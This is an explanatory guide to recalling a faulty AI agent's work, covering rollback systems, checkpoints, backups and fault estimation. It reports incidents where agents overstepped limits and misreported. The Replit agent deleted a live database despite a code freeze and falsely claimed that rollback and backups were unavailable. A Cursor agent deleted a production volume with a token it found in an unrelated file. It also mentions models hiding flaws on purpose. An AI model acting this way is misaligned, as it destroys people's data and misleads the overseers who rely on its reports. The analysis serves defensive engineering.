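| Current live value | Likely reason | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's value | Nobody has changed it since | Check what relies on it, then restore the old value or set a better one |
| The old value | Someone has already undone the change | Make sure the file doesn't still contain the agent's value |
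| Something else | Someone has changed it again | Remove only the agent's part, after asking whoever made the later change |

Some effects have left the organization altogether. If the accountant has already downloaded the shop's orders, correcting the firewall won't bring them back.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them:

| Class | How to undo it | Example |
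|---|---|---|
| No change | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file or querying a database |
| Directly reversible | An exact opposite exists | Turning on a setting, then turning it off |
| Compensable | No exact opposite exists, but a new action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then canceling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing offsets it, or doing so costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

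A compensating action, the new action used in the compensable class, offsets the earlier action without erasing it. For example, a refund offsets a charge, but the charge stays on the customer's statement.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no algorithm can avoid the cost of offsetting it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. It implies that a better model can't lower this cost afterwards, but a company can lower it in advance with better tools. It can add a cancel function to a booking tool, for example, or move irreversible steps to the end of a job.

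They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are in the first two classes. If eight of an agent's ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.8, and they expect at least 20% of its actions to cause some unavoidable harm if they turn out to be wrong. That only follows if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent with a single email tool may use it for most of its actions, so a company should count the actions in the agent's logs rather than its tools.

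An action can also move from one class to another over time. A deleted file is easy to recover until someone empties the trash. A recall may start long after an action has stopped being easy to undo.

### The saga pattern

The usual method for compensating actions comes from databases. A database normally treats a job as a single transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. If the job runs for hours, this could block everyone else from using the same data. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of short steps, each of which takes effect on its own and has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

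The accountant's access could be a saga of four steps:

| Step | Action | What to record | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Create an account | The account's number | C₁: delete the account |
| T₂ | Grant access to the orders | The permissions before and after | C₂: remove the access |
| T₃ | Add the accountant's address to the firewall rule | The old rule and the new address | C₃: remove the address |
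| T₄ | Email the accountant instructions | The recipient and the text | C₄: send a correction |

If the mail server rejects the email, the sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. If the email has gone out and the shop later cancels the arrangement, the shop starts with C₄. The reverse order matters because later steps can rely on earlier ones. If the agent deleted the account first, the command to remove its access might fail.

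Since each step takes effect immediately, other people can act on it before the saga ends. The accountant could log in before the email step fails, and C₂ wouldn't delete anything the accountant had saved. Compensating actions can fail too, so the system has to log which ones have finished and retry the rest. It also has to distinguish actions that are safe to repeat, such as removing an address, from those that aren't, such as refunding a customer.

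### Agent systems that undo a failed run

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. It records the data each agent works on, logs every operation with its reasons and compensating action, and keeps a graph of which operations depend on which. When an operation fails, the system uses the graph to decide what to compensate. In the paper's travel example, it cancels the hotel and the trains after a flight booking fails.

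The SagaLLM paper reports tests on planning puzzles, not live bookings. In one, a family is planning Thanksgiving dinner when the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive. SagaLLM stores constraints such as driving times outside the model's context, returns everyone to the last saved state and plans again from there. The puzzles test whether the system can keep a plan consistent, but not whether it can undo a change in somebody else's service.

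*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the recovery to the model. RAC logs each tool call and pairs tools with their opposites, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". The pairs can come from a developer or from the tool's description, and RAC uses a language model only if neither supplies one. When a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative. If that doesn't work, it compensates for the completed calls by running their opposites, starting with the most recent call, and reports the outcome to the agent.

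In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while ordinary agents failed every time. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. In another test, where a machine broke down permanently, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations once the researchers lifted its limits. Three runs per test are too few for a firm ranking. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it.

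RAC's weakest point is its assumption that a tool without a known compensating action has no side effects. If nobody had paired the email tool with a correction, RAC would skip the accountant's email during the rollback. In a recall, it would be safer to list every action taken with such a tool for a person to check.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services. Before it changes a resource, such as a group of servers, it saves the resource's state on a stack. It also scores how badly the whole service is doing:

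severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. After at most 20 commands, STRATUS calculates the score again. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent works back through the stack and restores each saved state. The undo agent follows fixed steps and makes no decisions. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

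STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved three when Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing its failed attempts, and two when they gave it a single attempt. The test is small and the model is old, but the gap suggests that a failed repair often makes the next attempt harder.

STRATUS assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact restoration is difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside services. The severity score would also have missed the shop's fault. Fewer payments failed after the agent added the retries, so the score would probably have improved even though customers were paying twice.

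*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can undo an agent's changes to both its own computer and a remote database. The system runs the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and saves the sandbox's files and running programs between tool calls. Requests to the database go through a proxy, an intermediary program that adds two commands to each change. One saves the affected rows beforehand, and the other records which rows the change touched. To undo a run, the system puts the old rows back in reverse order and restores the sandbox. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, along with a note that the rollback has happened.

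All this added 1% to the time taken by system administration tasks and 3% to the time taken by 50 database tasks. The prototype's proxy supports only database commands, and it rejects any request it can't make reversible. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the service.

### What checkpoints leave out

Most agents in use have something simpler, such as Claude Code's limited undo function. Guo and colleagues compared the checkpoints in other agent software and found similar gaps:

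| Checkpoint | What it restores | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's undo function | Edits made with its file-editing tools | Most effects of shell commands, and all outside services |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | The conversation and progress through a task | Files, running programs and outside services |
| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | The conversation and some files | Running programs and outside services |
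| Sandbox tools such as Podman and E2B | Files and running programs inside the sandbox | Outside services |

A partial restore can leave a system inconsistent. If an agent updates a database outside its sandbox and writes a report about the update inside it, restoring the sandbox deletes the report but not the update. The company then has a changed database and no report describing the change.

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat what it has already done. If its saved state dates from just before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, current checkpoint systems allow this. Ordinary programs prevent it by attaching a unique reference to each request, so the payment service can ignore a repeat. But an agent writes its request anew each time, so a reference derived from the wording may not match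 the earlier one.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to store the response to each completed action. If the restored agent tries the action again, it gets the stored response and the action isn't repeated. This works only if a response arrived. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from faults, includes a case where a payment service completes a charge but its reply is lost. The same thing went wrong at the shop. The safe course is to check with the payment service whether the charge went through before trying again.

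Restoring the agent often isn't enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These numbers are approximate because a language model made the judgments. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) also found that agents that operate a computer through its screen rarely tried to recover on their own and weren't good at it.

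### Undoing a change weeks later

All four undo systems deal with a run that has just failed, but in a recall the run usually succeeded and people have been working with the result for weeks.

Suppose the faulty version changed the delivery zone of 5,000 customers, and the shop has a saved copy of every row it touched. In the three weeks since, 300 of those customers have moved and entered new addresses. If the shop restores the entire saved rows, as Planarian would, parcels for those 300 customers will go to their old addresses. The shop should restore only the delivery zone, and only where it still has the value the faulty version wrote. Any zone that has changed again needs a separate check.

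The shop can find the double charges by comparing its orders with the card processor's records. By then, the support team will have refunded some customers and banks will have refunded others, so a script that refunds every double charge would pay these people twice. The shop has to check each charge for an earlier refund and give every new refund a fixed reference, so that running the script again doesn't repeat it.

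People may also have come to depend on a change that nobody should have made. If the accountant has used the new account for the September books, deleting it could stop work on the October books. It would be better to create a replacement with properly limited access, move the work over, and then delete the original.

### Replit: a backup the agent said did not exist

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and running software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to stop all changes.

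The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. The agent had also wrongly said that there were no automatic backups, as heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company did have backups and could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

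The incident was less serious than it first sounded because the program was a demonstration, but Lemkin still estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. He would have lost more if he had believed the agent about what could be recovered. An agent's statement about what is recoverable comes from the same model that made the mistake, so engineers should check it against the backup system.

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, tests and the live program. Changes now go into a separate development database, and a developer has to move them to the live one, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

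### PocketOS: backups on the deleted volume

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in the company's test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token, a digital key, that it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

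The backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old. Jer Crane, the founder, began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway, which keeps its own separate disaster backups, then restored the data.

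Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that volumes deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The new delay protects whole volumes, but not data deleted inside a database. After such a deletion, docrocket-mad was told in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. When docrocket-mad pointed to the PocketOS recovery, the reply was that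 this case was completely different and lacked the same safeguards.

In both incidents, people noticed the damage almost immediately. A 48-hour delay wouldn't help if a faulty version deleted the wrong records for two weeks before anyone noticed.

### Preparing systems for a recall

The company should keep backups where no agent can delete them, in a separate account with its own login and preferably in storage that blocks deletion until a set date. It should keep each backup for longer than it is likely to need to discover a fault. Anthropic took more than a month to trace the first of its faults in spring 2026, so 90 days is a more sensible minimum than 30. Engineers also need to practice restoring the backups. In a recall, they would normally load the old backup as a separate copy and use it to repair only the damaged records, because restoring the whole database would erase every order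 placed since the backup.

Infrastructure should be defined in files, and agents should change it only by proposing edits to those files. Each change then has an author, a date and an old value, and the provenance records for code also cover infrastructure such as the firewall. A daily comparison of the files with the live systems would catch changes that someone made directly. Backups are still necessary, because the files can recreate an empty database but not the data it held, such as orders.

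Credentials need to be narrow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that whenever a person or agent delegates work, the recipient should get only part of the delegator's permissions, for a limited time. An engineer who can change the test and live systems might give an agent access to only the test system for two hours, and the agent might give a helper agent permission only to read that system's logs.

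This wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent used a token it had found, not one it had been given. The company has to limit and expire every token an agent might find, including those that older scripts use. Separate credentials for each agent session also help in a recall, because the cloud provider's log then shows which session made which change, even if the company's own session log is incomplete.

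Finally, a person should approve irreversible actions before an agent takes them. Written instructions are too weak for this. Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, and PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings. The check has to be in the tool or the permission system, where the agent can't skip it.

Automatic checks of this kind can make an agent worse at its tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. The program scores every undo step from 0 to 1, using rules that a person wrote, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. The researchers tested six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business.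 For one small model on the airline tasks, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. For the strongest model on the shop tasks, it fell from 0.38 to 0.17, because the program also blocked changes that customers wanted.

These scores measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, so the check may be more useful than they indicate. Still, blocking everything that is hard to undo would make many agents useless. A company could let agents read freely and make reversible changes, as long as it logs the old values. For compensable actions, it could require a compensating action to be planned in advance. It could also hold outgoing emails for an hour so that they are easy to cancel. People would then have to approve only the irreversible actions, and they would be more likely to read each request because there would be fewer of them.

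## Judging whether the clean-up is complete

Even after the repairs, nobody at the shop can be sure that every fault is gone. Some affected artifacts may be missing from the engineers' list, and reviewers may have missed faults in others. Rereading the list can't reveal the missing artifacts, so the shop needs to separately estimate how many faults its reviewers overlooked and its coverage, which is the share of all affected artifacts that are on the list.

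### Estimating the total from two reviews

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If half of the marked animals are in the second group, that group probably contains about half of the population. In software inspection, each reviewer's list of faults is treated as a catch.

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same code without seeing each other's findings. Ana finds 60 faults, Ben finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's faults, so he presumably found about half of all the faults:

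estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults, which leaves about 20 in the code they reviewed.

If that code was only 70% of the affected work, and the rest has the same fault rate, there are about 143 faults in total (100 / 0.7). About 63 of them remain, 20 that Ana and Ben overlooked and 43 in work that nobody reviewed. A third reviewer of the same code could find at most 20, so the shop would probably gain more by searching for the missing artifacts.

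To estimate coverage, engineers have to check a random sample of work that isn't on the list. Suppose a company has listed 12,000 affected commits, and 50,000 others date from the same period. Engineers check 500 of those others by hand and find that 51 came from the faulty version or relied on its work. That suggests about 5,100 of the 50,000 are affected, so the list covers about 12,000 of 17,100 affected commits, or 70%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 65% to 76%. Engineers can also use the sample to check whether unlisted work has the same fault rate as listed work, which it may not if most of it came from a different harness.

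Applying the capture-recapture formula to two lists of commits, one from commit trailers and one from a detector, can overstate coverage. A single squash can cause both methods to miss the same commits.

### How accurate the estimates were

Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects with known totals. They used inspections from 1994 and 1995 in which software professionals at a NASA center looked for defects in requirements documents. For each document, they formed every possible team of a given size from its readers and calculated the estimate that each team's findings would have produced.

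With fewer than four reviewers, none of the methods was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. Even the best method for three reviewers had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five reviewers, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%. The documents were short, and two of them had only 27 and 29 defects. A recall with hundreds of faults would have less random variation, but the estimates would still tend to be too low.

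Correcting for that tendency is difficult. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) tried adjusting new estimates by the errors in earlier inspections and found that this has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* had more success with a procedure that chooses between capture-recapture and another estimation method. The procedure was no more accurate on average, but it avoided extreme errors.

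A rough estimate can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 defects, of which reviewers have found 20. Suppose the organization requires its reviews to find at least 57% of defects, the average in a survey of published inspections. If the total is estimated at 24, the review seems to have found 83% of the defects instead of the true 67%, but it passes either way. In the paper's simulations, the best method for two reviewers led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

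Ana and Ben's review comfortably meets that standard, having found 80 of 100 faults. But if faults in the work outside their scope are counted, the shop has found only 80 of 143, or 56%, which is just below the threshold.

### Faults that every reviewer misses

Ana and Ben's estimate depends on their finding faults independently and on all faults being about equally easy to find. If the code also contained 100 faults that neither of them could recognize, their lists would be the same and they would still estimate 100 faults, although the true total would be 200.

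El Emam and Laitenberger simulated a milder version with two equally capable reviewers and 30 defects, 20 of them hard to see. On average, the pair found about 12 defects. The median estimate of the total was about 13, so about one defect seemed to remain when there were about 18. When all 30 defects were easy to see, the median estimate was only 3% too low.

AI reviewers make this problem worse if they share blind spots. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge whether modules of hardware design code met their specifications. Three of the models answered five times per module, and each gave the same answer all five times on 93–94% of modules. Two runs of one model are therefore not independent reviews. Their lists would overlap almost completely, and the formula would suggest that hardly anything was left. Pairing a person with a model would work better.

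False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Across the 12 models, Mahmud counted 325 rejections of correct modules and only 59 missed bugs. If Ana and Ben each reported 20 extra faults that didn't exist, with none in common, the formula would give 80 × 70 / 30, or about 187. Someone has to confirm each reported fault before counting it.

If a model may have hidden flaws on purpose, the estimate provides almost no information about them, because such flaws are meant to get past every reviewer. For example, two careful reviews of the XZ project's Git commits could have agreed completely and still missed the backdoor's trigger. In that case, a low estimate is a reason to trust the review of ordinary mistakes, but not to put the code back on a sensitive system.

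### Planting known faults

A company can also test its reviewers by planting faults in a copy of the code, a method Mills proposed in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. If the company plants 40 faults, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 60 real ones, they have found 75% of the planted faults. If real faults are equally easy to find, the code has 60 / 0.75 = 80 real faults, of which 20 are still undiscovered.

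Planting known faults can help estimate how many real ones remain, but only if the planted faults are as easy to find as the real ones, which is hard to ensure. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares the problem to counting fish. Wardens who tag chub can estimate the number of chub in a lake from the tagged fish that anglers catch, but they can't reliably estimate the number of trout this way, because trout may be harder to catch. Real faults may likewise be harder to find than planted ones.

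Mahmud compared how often models miss real and planted bugs in 42 hardware designs. For each design, the models reviewed one version with a real bug, usually written by a language model, and one with a bug planted by making a small change. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a company using planted bugs to estimate how many real ones were missed would have expected about a third of the actual number. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to spot because they often alter one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right.

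Planting real faults from the faulty version is therefore better. The shop could take commits it has already confirmed as faulty and give them to reviewers who haven't seen them. If the shop still has access to the faulty version, it could also run that version on new tasks in a test environment and plant the mistakes it makes. Somebody was still able to recognize all of these faults, so catching every planted one doesn't rule out subtler faults.

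Poor results are more conclusive. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) planted errors in a table of information from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It didn't notice two swapped columns or the swapped rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. A company that got such results on its manuals would know the AI check was useless for them, however many real mistakes they contained.

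A handful of planted defects isn't enough to compare review methods. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, ran several AI review set-ups three times each on eight planted defects. One set-up found 22 of 24 and another found 14, but repeated runs on the same defect tend to give the same result. After Kwon allowed for that, none of the differences between set-ups was statistically significant. Kwon estimates that a useful comparison would need 12 to 25 different defects, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help.

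### Rehearsing a recall

A company can test how well it would clean up after a faulty model before a real fault occurs. It picks a past model version, pretends that version was faulty, and has its engineers carry out the recall on a copy of the system. The version should be one that ran several months earlier, so that the exercise shows whether the necessary logs still exist.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
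|---|---|
| Time to a full list | Start the clock when managers name the version and dates; stop it when the engineers consider their list complete |
| Coverage | Have other people trace a random sample of artifacts by hand, then count how many of the affected ones are on the list |
| Time to remove the work | Revert or repair everything on the list in the copy, until the programs build, start and pass trusted tests |

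The people who trace the sample shouldn't rely on the same records as the engineers, or they will miss the same artifacts. They could use the model provider's bills, the agents' session logs and the memories of the developers involved. If they find 60 affected artifacts and 42 are on the list, coverage is 70%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require a sample of about 320 affected artifacts.

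The company should also count the artifacts that were listed by mistake and have nothing wrong with them, since each one takes time to review. In the copy, engineers can record how many reverts conflict, which programs break and how much good work is lost. They can practice refunds on a test version of the payment service, but they can't test how customers or banks would react.

Database operators set targets for how long a recovery may take and how much recent work it may lose. Ding and colleagues found no such targets for agents with lasting memory, so for now a company has to compare its results with those from its own earlier rehearsals.

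### Testing an agent's memory with AOEP-v0

A rehearsal should include the agents' saved notes, which are easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0) for testing them. It feeds a memory system a series of events, such as a user saving a billing address, a restart that repeats the same request, a colleague proposing a different address, and a request to delete it. The system is then asked neutral questions, and its answers are used to infer what it has kept. Fixed rules, not a language model, decide the score, and the system's own claim to have behaved correctly doesn't count.

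The protocol has two scores. One measures whether the system performs required actions, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission has expired, reporting a conflict and logging a rollback. The other measures whether it avoids leaks, such as a deleted address that still turns up. The scores must be separate because a system that stores nothing would pass every leak check.

The pilot tested seven systems on nine patterns of events:

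| System | Duties fulfilled, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that applies the protocol's rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory at all | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| An imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts from events | 4 | 38 |
| The actual Mem0 software, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text systems usually detected when a value had been deleted, but they didn't track current permissions, unresolved conflicts or rollbacks. The systems that extract facts did worse because they dropped an event's links to permissions and deletions when condensing it. Mem0 kept a deleted billing address and an address from an untrusted source in memory.

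This is weak evidence about current products. The main tests used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read the memories. Three other small models did no better with the full text, but a much stronger one might work out the current permissions from that text. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether adding the missing records to the fact-extracting systems would solve the problem. The protocol also doesn't measure how long a recovery takes or what it costs.

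The shop could still use the method. It could give a test agent a false note about retries, let the agent summarize it, delete the note, and then assign a payment task to see whether the retries come back.

### Deciding when to stop

The company can't review forever, so it has to compare the cost of another check with the harm it might prevent. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, stops when the estimated fault rate among the remaining items falls below

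cost of one check / value of finding one fault

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the fault rate in work that nobody has reviewed:

remaining rate = overall rate × (1 − share found) / (1 − share reviewed)

Suppose 9% of the 12,000 commits are faulty, and the company finds 60% of the faults by reviewing the riskiest quarter of the commits. The other 9,000 commits then contain about 430 faults, a rate of 4.8% (0.09 × 0.4 / 0.75). If a review costs $50 and a fault in payment code costs $2,000 on average, reviewing payment code is worthwhile when the fault rate is above 2.5%. For an internal tool where a fault costs $200, the threshold is 25%. At 4.8%, the company should keep reviewing payment code and leave the internal tool to normal maintenance.

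A short run of sound commits can be luck, so a cautious company can wait until the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is below the limit, one of the options in *AdaStop*. For the payment code, this would take about 150 randomly chosen commits in a row without a fault. The company also has to include the harm from faults that reviewers can't recognize, which a run of sound commits can't measure.

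A test has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision, as *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) points out. If the shop has already decided to rewrite its payment function, it needn't estimate how many faults the old one still contains. But this rule applies to tests one at a time, and several tests can be useful together even if none would change the decision alone.

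The number of remaining faults matters less than how many people they affect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose a measure based on users' reports. If 200 reports include four defects that were each reported by only one user, the chance that the next report concerns an unknown defect is about 4 / 200, or 2%. This estimate is too high on average, but it can be too low in individual cases. In a simulation with 25 reports and 20 equally common defects, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of cases.

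The shop would need a record of every encounter with a defect, not just a list of the defects. It would also have to look for customers who paid twice without noticing, because they would not report it.

When the company stops reviewing, it should keep the list, the logs and the search for the known flaw, and run that search on every new change. It should decide in advance what would reopen the recall, such as finding a faulty payment commit that was never on the list.
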